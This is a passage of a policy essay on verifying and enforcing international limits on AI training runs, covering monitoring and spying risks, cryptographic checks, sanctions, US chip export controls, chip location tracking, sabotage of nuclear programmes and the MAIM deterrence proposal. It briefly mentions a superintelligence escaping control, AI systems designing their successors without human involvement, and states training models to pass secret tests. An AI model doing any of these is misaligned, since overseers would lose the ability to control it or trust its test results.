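Computers could take over some of the work of inspectors, who might be spies, but Daley argues that better analysis improves spying as well as detection. His example is an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a threshold and let monitors follow it. A program good enough to spot an undeclared run in records of chip use might also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable the country's computing supply is. Combined with satellite images,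 job advertisements and scientific papers, even brief compliance reports could reveal a development schedule. The inspected state also has to consider what future systems might extract from stored data.

In the numerical example, suppose better analysis raised the detection rate of light inspection from 40% to 60%. An agreement would become possible, unless the same analysis also raised the value of war to A from 61 to more than 64. Daley fears a spiral in which a government afraid of spying restricts access, the restriction leaves doubts about compliance, politicians on the other side use the doubts to demand more access, and the first government becomes more afraid. This could occur before either state had broken any rule. Daley does not measure these effects, so his argument establishes a danger without showing that it would outweigh the gain in detection.

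Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) compares monitoring tools by how much "demonstrable control" they give the inspected state, which wants proof that a tool collects the agreed information and nothing else. Human inspectors give it little. The hosts can choose an inspector's route and confiscate the notes, but they can't control where the inspector looks or what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera with a known resolution gives more control. Vaynman judges that AI would give very little, because governments keep their systems secret and nobody can be sure what an algorithm will infer. She concludes that using AI for monitoring would probably make agreements less likely.

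### Whether a check can keep the secret

Simple, open software may escape this objection. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) proposes checks in which a state runs an agreed program on its own private data and shows its rival only the result. Cryptographic methods let the rival confirm that the right program ran on the right data. Both sides can read the program beforehand to make sure that it stores and sends nothing extra, which nobody can do with a human inspector. The program is much easier to check if it is short and only adds up computing time than if it is an AI model that looks for suspicious patterns.

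Such a check could reveal very little. If the only possible results are yes and no, monthly checks at twenty data centres would produce 720 results over three years. For a state that kept the agreement, nearly all of them would be the same, so a rival would learn almost nothing from them beyond the state's compliance. A report of the exact computing time used would reveal far more.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has already demonstrated part of this with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They inspected code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without any of them revealing its data to the others. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the approach at scale now. It relies on confidential computing, a commercial technology in recent Nvidia chips that keeps data hidden while the chip works on it.

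The participants in this demonstration wanted it to succeed, and none of them was a hostile government. Harack warns that the makers of confidential computing did not design it to withstand the United States or China, and that relying on it for state secrets would be foolhardy. Daley cites an experiment in which researchers measured and reduced the information that leaked from six narrow verification tasks. He thinks the experiment is useful, but that it is still conjecture that governments could separate compliance data from secrets throughout a monitoring system.

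For greater secrecy, Harack proposes that chips produce a cryptographic commitment for each computation, which identifies the data without revealing it. The inspected state would later bring the data to a jointly verified centre, where a program would check the data against the commitments and apply the agreed tests. The inspecting state may also need to keep some tests secret, because a rival that knew them could train its models to pass.

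The method also covers only chips that produce the fingerprints, so it can't rule out a training run on hidden chips. Cryptography can't conceal a building that inspectors have to visit, and a rival could use a list of declared data centres to choose targets. Declaring the largest sites may add little danger, because satellites can usually find them already. A state that expected its rival to attack would lose more by declaring the smaller ones.

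## Sanctions and chip export controls as enforcement

Even a check that reveals no military secrets can only establish whether a state has complied. If it hasn't, the other parties must decide how to respond. The usual penalty short of force is to restrict trade, finance or aid until the violator changes course. For a cap on AI training runs, the obvious penalty is to stop selling the violator advanced chips, as the United States already does with China for other reasons.

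### How a sanction works and how it can backfire

A government that loses export earnings or foreign loans to sanctions has a reason to give way, provided it knows what would bring them back. Sanctions can also deny a violator an input it needs to continue the violation, which makes its willingness to give way matter less. Even if sanctions fail to move their target, other states may still learn from them what they would lose by committing the same offence.

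Cutting off a country's chip supply would do little about a breakout already under way, because a large training run may take only a month and a country that already owns the chips can finish it without new supplies. The cut-off would reduce what that country could train a year or two later. Like a cap on chip production, it would therefore lengthen the response window in Gan's model. A government that saw the cut-off coming could weaken this effect by stockpiling chips.

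Sanctions can strengthen the government they are meant to weaken. Leaders blame the hardship on a foreign enemy, and citizens who disliked them may rally behind them. Dafoe and colleagues found a strong reaction of this sort to a deadly attack in their experiments, but they did not test a trade penalty. Firms that can't buy abroad also turn to suppliers at home, who use the extra revenue to improve their products, so the next cut-off does less damage. In the opening example of deterrence, the penalty of 30 would no longer deter cheating once domestic substitutes reduced it below 20. The sanctioned country may also retaliate by withholding something the other side needs.

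### Why successful sanctions are hard to see

Scholars have mostly judged sanctions a weak tool. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who compiled the standard list of cases, counted 34% of those between 1900 and 1990 as successes. Robert Pape reviewed the same cases and counted only 5% as successes. Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that such figures leave out most of the successes, because a state that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they begin.

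Studies that cover only imposed sanctions can understate how well sanctions work because of a selection effect. They leave out the governments that the threat alone deterred. Suppose twenty governments consider a forbidden weapons programme, and fifteen drop the idea because they fear sanctions. The other five go ahead and are sanctioned, and one of them then gives up. A researcher who studies only the imposed sanctions finds one success in five, even though the threat and the sanctions together prevented or ended sixteen of the twenty programmes.

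The same low success rate would appear if sanctions were useless and the fifteen governments had lost interest for other reasons. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher needs cases in which a government threatened sanctions but never imposed them. Only five of the 116 cases on the standard list fit that description. Governments often make threats over security in private, and both sides may want to keep them secret.

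Drezner found more sanctions threats in American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection, where US procedures require officials to state threats formally. He gathered 195 cases from other scholars' data and counted a case as a success only if the target made significant concessions and carried them out.

| Subject of the dispute | Cases that ended with a threat | Success rate | Cases in which sanctions followed | Success rate |
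|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environmental protection | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

Of the 115 successes, 90 came without any sanction taking effect. The difference is statistically strong overall and in the labour and environmental cases, but in the trade cases it narrowly misses the loosest conventional threshold for significance.

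Pape and others object that disputes about tuna nets differ from disputes about security, where the stakes are higher and force is a possibility. Drezner replies that most security cases on the standard list involved only modest demands, and that at least six statistical studies found no evidence that military threats helped sanctions succeed. He adds that higher stakes would lower the success rate of threats and sanctions alike, so the comparison between them would still hold. That reply is reasonable, but a government can't learn from it how often a threat over weapons would work.

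The table also does not show that governments do better to threaten sanctions without imposing them, because willing targets concede when threatened and sanctions fall on the more stubborn ones. In many of the environmental cases, the target conceded within days of the sanctions, apparently because it had thought the threat was a bluff. If a government never carried out its threats, fewer and fewer states would concede to them.

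In Drezner's own model, sanctions lead to a lasting deadlock when the two sides can't divide what they are arguing about and both expect more conflict later. Each fears that a concession today will weaken it in the next dispute. The United States and China are in roughly this position over advanced AI, so the high success rate for threats against American trading partners is a poor guide to how China would respond.

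### Sanctions against nuclear programmes

Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) attributes much of this decline to the United States. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, and Washington began to use sanctions regularly against states that sought the bomb.

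Miller finds that American sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes did not halt those already under way, but did deter governments from starting new ones. The states most dependent on American trade and protection had the most to lose, so they did not start programmes. That left only isolated, inward-looking regimes to pursue the bomb and suffer the sanctions, which is why the sanctions appear to fail so often. He supports the argument with a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions episodes, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Both had begun programmes and gave them up under American pressure. They are exceptions to the finding about existing programmes, but both depended on the United States for their defence.

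This dependence makes the statistics hard to interpret. A country that relies on the United States for protection has more to lose from American sanctions, but it also has less need for a bomb of its own. Miller's argument would be weaker if such countries went without nuclear weapons more because they had American protection than because they feared losing it.

Other scholars have largely accepted his conclusion. In a roundtable on his later book for ISSF, an international security research forum, Julia MacDonald calls his account of the role of US sanctions convincing. The roundtable also includes doubts about whether threats of sanctions can stay credible when each American party is tempted to abandon the other's commitments, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal. Miller himself has written that North Korea's success in building nuclear weapons is hard to explain with most theories in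 the field.

If the pattern carries over to AI, the effectiveness of sanctions would depend heavily on where governments set a compute threshold. Miller finds that sanctions can keep states from starting something, which is all that a cap above the size of today's training runs would require, while a lower cap would require states to stop something they already do. The pattern also suggests that American sanctions would influence smaller countries with data centres far more than they would influence China.

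### What the chip controls enforce

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. These controls are the closest existing case to a chip penalty under an AI agreement, but they enforce a unilateral American policy. China has not agreed to limit its training runs, so it cannot violate such a limit, and the US government has not named a limit that China could accept in return for an end to the controls.

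Drezner defines economic coercion as disrupting trade "unless the target acquiesces to an articulated demand". The chip controls come with no such demand, so by this definition they are denial rather than coercion. They are useful evidence about evasion, substitution and retaliation, but poor evidence about whether fear of losing chips would keep a state in a treaty it had signed.

The controls also shrink the penalty available to enforce a treaty. Suppose again that a violation is worth 10 to China, that the chance of detection is one in two, and that access to foreign chips is worth 30. If the United States already withholds chips worth 20, it can threaten to take away only the remaining 10, and the expected loss of 5 is too small to deter the violation. Washington could restore the deterrent by selling the chips again under the treaty, because it could then threaten to stop.

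### Moves and countermoves, 2022–2025

After the first controls, Washington spent much of its effort closing gaps in its own rules. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, made versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800, which stayed within the 2022 limits. In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed the limits to cover them. This cycle can continue without any action by the Chinese government, as long as customers want chips and companies want to sell them.

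China's retaliation is easier to identify in December 2024. On 2 December the Biden administration widened the controls, and the next day Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation for the chip curbs. But a ministry is unlikely to draft such an order overnight. Beijing had required licences for gallium and germanium exports since August 2023, and had probably prepared the ban in advance as a response to the next American step.

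The dispute over chips then merged with one over trade. China put export controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) links the rare earth controls to the tariffs, so counting them as a reaction to chip controls would be a mistake.

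On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an affiliates rule that, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign firm they owned at least half of. The bureau said it wanted to stop those companies from buying through legally separate subsidiaries. Ten days later Beijing greatly expanded its rare-earth controls and, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), added controls on lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds.

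The timing makes the Chinese measures look like a response to the affiliates rule, but their breadth suggests that officials had been working on them for more than ten days. Although the rule continued the American effort to close gaps, from Beijing's perspective it restricted many more companies at once, whatever the motive. Each government could therefore see the other as the one that had escalated. That is enough to produce a spiral, though the same events are also consistent with both governments having planned to tighten controls anyway.

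The exchange stopped because each side could seriously damage the other. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite. The Straits Times credits Chinese export controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and the two governments agreed to suspend their newest measures, the US affiliates rule and China's October controls, for a year. China also suspended its December 2024 minerals ban.

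This truce suggests that restricting chip exports may not be an easy penalty to impose. A government that plans to punish a violation has to consider what the violator can withhold in return. If that retaliation would hurt the government more than the violation does, the violator has reason to doubt the threat.

### The truce and the rule on remote computing

In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the American rule on hold until 10 January 2027, and China extended its pause on the rare-earth controls to the same date. Besides the AI dialogue, Xi's visit to Washington in September produced an agreement on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the Indian newspaper Mint.

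On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced another rule. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. According to the Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere that offers Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Most shipments of such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence.

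The limit is low for anyone who wants to train a large model. Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so 12 million units is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, these chips would need 38 days for a run of 10²⁴ operations and more than a year for one of 10²⁵. The rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres, which makes it harder to split a run between them. It resembles a compute threshold, except that it limits the size of the machine a customer can rent instead of the size of the run.

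Suppliers are largely responsible for verification in this scheme. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers are Chinese, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres that already sell Chinese companies more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau also says it may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. If Miller is right about dependence, these threats to third countries could be more effective than any of Washington's threats against China itself.

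The rule's stated purpose was to stop customers from getting round existing restrictions. It followed a domestic scandal, and no Chinese measure seems to have prompted it. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) describes criticism of the Commerce Department for failing to stop the smuggling of Nvidia chips and for leaving Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting them, off its blacklist. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says officials in Beijing blame divisions within the Trump administration.

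A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded by accusing Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. But a week later, on 24 November, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban until 27 January 2027.

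In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Chinese trade researcher Zhou Mi calls the extension a sign of goodwill. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, stresses its limits, telling Voice of America that China still requires licences for these minerals and still bans sales to the US military. The suspension also outlasts the rest of the truce by 17 days, which gives Beijing time to see what Washington does before deciding on the minerals.

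Beijing held back in November, although a simple version of the spiral model would have predicted retaliation. Reimposing its controls would probably have ended a truce that also benefits China. Zhu Feng, a Chinese scholar whom NDTV also quotes, thinks the scandal at Nvidia could still set off a major escalation. The day after the minerals announcement, Washington said it planned new tariffs, including a 20% rate on China, and Beijing again reserved the right to respond.

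### Whether the controls slowed China down

Supporters of the controls want to deny China computing power for large training runs. Critics think the controls have mainly given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. The controls could have both effects, because a chip shortage can slow training in the short term while increasing Chinese chipmakers' sales, which help fund the factories that eventually end the shortage.

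DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The run took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, far fewer than many people had expected for such a capable model. So better methods can make up for some missing chips. But a year later, in its report on V3.2, DeepSeek admitted that the model knew less about the world than the leading American ones because its training had used less computing. This is unusually good evidence that computing power was a constraint, since a company gains little by advertising that its product is behind.

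Chinese chipmaking was also limited in 2025. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said in June that the company's best chips were a generation behind American ones and that it made up the difference by joining many together. That month Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had a policy to defend, but his estimate is consistent with Ren's description.

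Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had called the controls a failure the month before, arguing that they had spurred Chinese competitors and taken away much of Nvidia's Chinese market. He had sales at stake, and it is also hard to say how much of China's progress the controls caused, because Beijing had been subsidising chipmakers for years before 2022. The chip restrictions probably brought those companies customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, while the restrictions on manufacturing equipment made it harder for the chipmakers to supply them.

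Renting chips abroad is also a way to evade export controls. Singh reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that these chips could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the new rule cut off all the rented chips when they made up a quarter of capacity, a project that would have taken 90 days on all of China's capacity would take 120. The 30-day delay would be useful if a response takes months to organise, but large runs would still be possible.

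Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China. His claim is unverified. If he is right, the quality of those models is little evidence of what Chinese chips can do, and it can't show that the controls are pointless, since the developers would have succeeded by evading them.

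The chip export controls have probably made large training runs in China slower and more expensive, at least through 2025, while strengthening the companies that could eventually make such controls useless. Nobody has measured how much the controls have strengthened those companies. If a treaty relied on chip cut-offs as a penalty, the penalty would therefore weaken over time, and it would weaken faster if governments used it often.

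### Chips that report their location

Smuggling would be harder if chips had a way to verify their location. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. The Trump administration also recommended exploring the idea in its AI plan in July.

The simplest way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could use this to confirm that a chip was not in China. A slow reply would not show that the chip was far away, since a poor connection also causes delay. And if smugglers could extract the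 key, a cheap device near the server could answer in the chip's place.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" (hidden functions that give outsiders access to a device) in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and Washington had just agreed to let it resume sales there. The regulator cited calls in Congress for chip tracking, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, and in August its chief security officer added that they had no "kill switches" either and should never have any.

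Reuters reported in the same month that American officials had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were separate devices, not built into Nvidia's chips, but they showed that the United States was willing to track such equipment covertly.

Beijing may have feared that the United States could locate or disable the chips Chinese companies depended on. It also wanted those companies to buy from Huawei, and that summer the authorities discouraged them from buying the H20. Warning of a security risk served this purpose whether or not officials believed the warning. As with the Baruch Plan, a state's refusal does not show whether it wants to cheat or fears sabotage.

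Nvidia could not settle the matter by denying it, because an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors and a buyer can't check them all for hidden functions. Harack's software checks would only partly solve this problem, since both governments would still have to trust the chip that runs the program. Using Chinese chips instead would not remove the problem. Washington would hardly accept a Huawei chip's report that a Chinese data centre was within the limit.

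A verification device attached to the outside of the machine, built from parts that both governments had chosen at random and taken apart, would be easier to accept than one inside a rival's chip. It would also have to report more than the chip's location, because a chip in Malaysia can pass every location test while training a model for a company in Beijing. The November 2026 rule is meant to close that gap. If Chinese companies respond to location checks by replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, fewer of the chips in China will report anything to outsiders.

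## Sabotage and military strikes as enforcement

Cutting off the supply of chips is too slow to stop a breakout already under way, so other governments might have to damage the project itself, through secret sabotage or open attack. States have done both to nuclear programmes, sometimes because they feared what a rival would be able to do later, whether or not it had broken a rule.

### Why a state may attack before its rival grows stronger

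Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war now would take all of it in both periods. One state has a 0.7 chance of winning now but only a 0.3 chance later, because its rival is growing stronger. A war reduces its payoff by 0.1 whenever it happens. Its expected payoff from fighting now is 0.7 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.3.

If the declining state waits, it can get at most 1 today, when its rival offers everything. In the second period it could expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a war, so the rival would have no reason to give it more than that. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2, and the declining state attacks whatever its rival offers. If its later chance of winning were 0.5, waiting could bring 1.4, and the two states could make a deal.

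If the rival suffers the same losses from this war, it gets 0.3 × 2 − 0.1, or 0.5. If it instead gave up the whole first period and promised 0.4 in the second, the declining state would get 1.4 and the rival 0.6, so both would do better than by fighting. But the declining state knows that the rival could safely break this promise once it was stronger. James Fearon set out this logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Robert Powell extended it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power.

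This can happen even if neither state is greedy or mistaken. An inspector's report that the rival has broken no rules would not help, because the declining state fears what the rival will be able to do later. A cap on training runs might help if it kept the declining state's later chance of winning at 0.4 or more.

Sabotage can also slow the shift. Suppose a secret operation reduced the saboteur's payoff by 0.05 but kept the later chance at 0.5. Waiting would then be worth up to 1.35, slightly more than war, so the ability to do limited damage could prevent a larger conflict. But if retaliation reduced the saboteur's payoff by more than another 0.05, war would again be the better choice.

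The example also leaves out the chance that the rival government falls, or that other powers persuade it to give up its programme, as happened in Libya. INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an analysis from an Israeli security institute, lists these possibilities among the reasons to hold back from a strike. If there were an even chance that a new government would concede 0.5 in the second period instead of 0.2, waiting would again be worth up to 1.35.

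### Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Israel claimed the raid had set back Iraq's nuclear ambitions by at least a decade. Much of the world condemned the attack at first, but many Western officials later counted it as a success, according to the University of Southern California's Dornsife College.

Iraqi sources that became available later suggest a different result. *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer's history of the programme, draws on them and finds that the attack set off a secret effort to build a weapon where none had existed before. Iraq's earlier work had been "both directionless and disorganized", according to her article as quoted by USC Dornsife. France had also promised to shut the reactor down if it found Iraq using it for weapons. After the raid, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in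 scientists and money at the main nuclear site, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

Braut-Hegghammer also found that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, which its defenders can cite in its favor. They can also argue that Saddam would have wanted a bomb anyway. He was already at war with Iran, and he meant the reactor to teach Iraqi scientists skills they would need if he later acquired a larger reactor outside international inspection. The raid may therefore have hastened a decision he was already preparing to make.

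In *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006), Richard Betts gives the raid even less credit, saying there is no evidence that it delayed Iraq's weapons programme. HuffPost's *The Bombing of Osirak* is more favourable to the raid but still concludes that Saddam would have got his bomb if inspectors had not entered Iraq after the Gulf War, which implies that the raid only delayed him.

The political scientist Scott Silverstone cites the 1981 raid on Osirak as an example of what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which a military operation succeeds but leaves the attacker less safe in the long run. The growth of Iraq's programme after the raid fits this description, although nobody can know how large the programme would have become otherwise.

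### Attacks on other nuclear programmes

States have considered attacking nuclear facilities much more often than they have done it. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys the cases in which governments bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and finds that attacks are relatively rare. The commitment problem gives states a reason for war, but other considerations usually outweigh it.

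In a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer counts only three attacks that were aimed narrowly at a nuclear programme and took place either outside a wider war over the same territory or separately from that war's main campaigns: the Allied operations against a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, the Osirak raid, and Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected Syrian reactor. The Syrian strike is the best case for force because Syria did not go on to build a bomb.

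She suggests that the effect depends on how advanced the programme is. A state with few facilities may decide that rebuilding would cost too much, and may struggle to find foreign suppliers. An attack could deter or encourage a state that is partway to making its own nuclear material, because it makes a bomb more expensive but also gives the state a new reason to want one. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild fastest, and its officials and scientists have the most invested in doing so, so an attack may speed up its work.

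This hypothesis is plausible but rests on very few cases, and the sample is biased because governments have tended to attack programmes early and leave alone those close to producing a weapon. There is therefore little evidence about strikes on advanced programmes, which most closely resemble AI development in the United States and China. Both countries have the engineers and money to rebuild a data centre. Rebuilding would be much harder for a smaller country that had imported all its chips, so force, like the sanctions Miller studied, would probably work best against the states that matter least.

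### The strikes on Iran in 2025

Iran's programme was near the advanced end of this scale. In 2011 Braut-Hegghammer warned that Iran could already produce material for a bomb, that its leaders did not seem to have agreed to build one, and that an attack might lead them to agree.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later, partly to disable the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists these strikes among the precedents for using force to uphold an AI treaty.

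Iran responded with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors left the country in early July. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on terms for resuming inspections. By November inspectors had visited some undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones. The IAEA reported that it had been unable since the strikes to verify Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. When the agency's board demanded an account of the material, Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

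The strikes heavily damaged plants that inspectors had been able to enter, and left the outside world knowing less about the material that mattered most. Similarly, after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 for obstructing inspections, inspectors did not return for almost four years. Both countries had limited access before they were bombed, so force cannot explain the whole loss. Still, a government considering an attack on a data centre has to weigh the possible loss of inspections everywhere else in the target country.

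### The proposal for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, will create the same pressure for preventive action. A state with sole control of such a system might develop weapons that cancelled its rivals' nuclear deterrents, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everybody. Either risk would give rivals a reason to stop the project, and no assurance about its peaceful purpose would satisfy them.

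The resulting form of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), depends on each power expecting others to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The possible responses escalate from spying to secret sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and then wider hostilities, which could include threats against targets unrelated to AI. A government would escalate only as far as it had to, and its rival could back down at any stage.

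Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the great powers' position. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could still reach it through its staff or software. A government should therefore expect to lose a project if any capable rival considers it an unacceptable risk. The arrangement requires a common understanding of the situation but no treaty.

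However, they think keeping it stable would take work. Governments would have to explain their escalation ladders to each other, so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a war. They would need ways to disable a project without missiles, and should place data centres far from cities in case missiles were used anyway. They would also have to keep large stocks of chips away from reckless regimes and extremist groups. Inspections would help governments tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. They should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to retaliation.

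MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War, but under MAIM states threaten to act before a rival has attacked anyone, rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. If that comparison holds, the loss of access in Iran is also evidence about MAIM.

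Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that the original MAIM proposal blurs prediction and recommendation. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that, apart from export controls, states were not visibly threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, which weakens the case for MAIM as a prediction. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that national security officials will come to see the danger and that norms will follow, noting that nuclear deterrence would also have sounded absurd in 1930. If they are right, MAIM describes how states may behave later but does not yet restrain them.

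### Where the line is

AI research has no event as recognisable as a nuclear attack, so Wildeford and Delaney expect a rival to advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that the tools used to speed up research improve gradually, and that developers often can't predict what a model will be able to do. A foreign government relying on spies would know even less than the developers.

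Hendrycks and Khoja name one red line that they would treat as grounds for sabotage, an "intelligence recursion" in which a huge number of AI systems begin designing their successors without human involvement. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a government could respond, and that other states might not notice in time if the process took only weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if this one proved too late.

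They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without specifying the threshold, and no rival has tested it by taking down the US power grid. Governments could begin with a vague warning and refine it through regular talks.

The power grid is a weak comparison because no country routinely blacks out a rival's cities, so a vague threat against doing so doesn't disrupt normal behaviour. AI companies, however, improve their research tools all the time. If nobody knows which improvement would trigger an attack, a vague threat either endangers normal commercial work or loses credibility as repeated improvements go unanswered.

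### What a rival can see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would often misjudge each other's progress, for four reasons. First, chips and data centres are poor measures of progress because better methods can matter as much. He cites the surprise that DeepSeek's R1 model caused in Washington in January 2025. Second, a breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it. Third, the work takes place in many laboratories at many sites. Fourth, spying raises tension, because information that reveals a rival's progress can also help the spy's own country catch up.

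Most alarms can be false even when intelligence agencies catch most real threats. Suppose, hypothetically, that five in a hundred rival projects are real bids for dominance, and that agencies flag 90% of those and 10% of the harmless projects. They would flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 harmless projects, so about two in three alarms would be false. If inspections cut the share of harmless projects flagged to 1%, only about one alarm in six would be false.

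Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that MAIM gives states a reason to accept inspections, because a state that shows that its work is harmless is less likely to be sabotaged. MIRI finds this circular because a state must see a violation before it can carry out its threat, but under MAIM its rivals accept the inspections that would reveal one only if the threat has already worked.

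MAIM also increases the danger of inspection that Coe and Vaynman describe. Each government would have to keep its most valuable computing sites visible and easy to damage, when its rivals have announced that they may damage them. A government might accept this if its rivals were equally exposed, but would probably hide what it could if it thought it had more to lose than they did.

### Whether sabotage would work

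Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers can go back to earlier versions of a model, and companies can rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping them, though MIRI admits that the sample is small.

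A delay may not be enough to deter anyone if the prize is world dominance. MIRI expects governments to compensate by threatening targets unrelated to AI. That would change the threat from denial, which makes the forbidden act fail, to punishment, which makes the state regret it. Punishment is usually more dangerous because it has no natural limit.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, raise a related problem. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose a finished project would be worth 10 and sabotage would stop it four times in five. Starting would be worth 2 on average, so the threat would deter the state only if the attempt cost more than 2.

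Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps going. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. It might choose safer methods if the threat was tied to the riskiest ones. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would know its intentions and could prepare. The first two points are sound, and in the example they amount to raising the cost of an attempt above 2. The third is doubtful because, as in the earlier example of threats under uncertainty, the threat makes a frightened state behave like an ambitious one, and both would protect their data centres.

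### Who did it, and who strikes first

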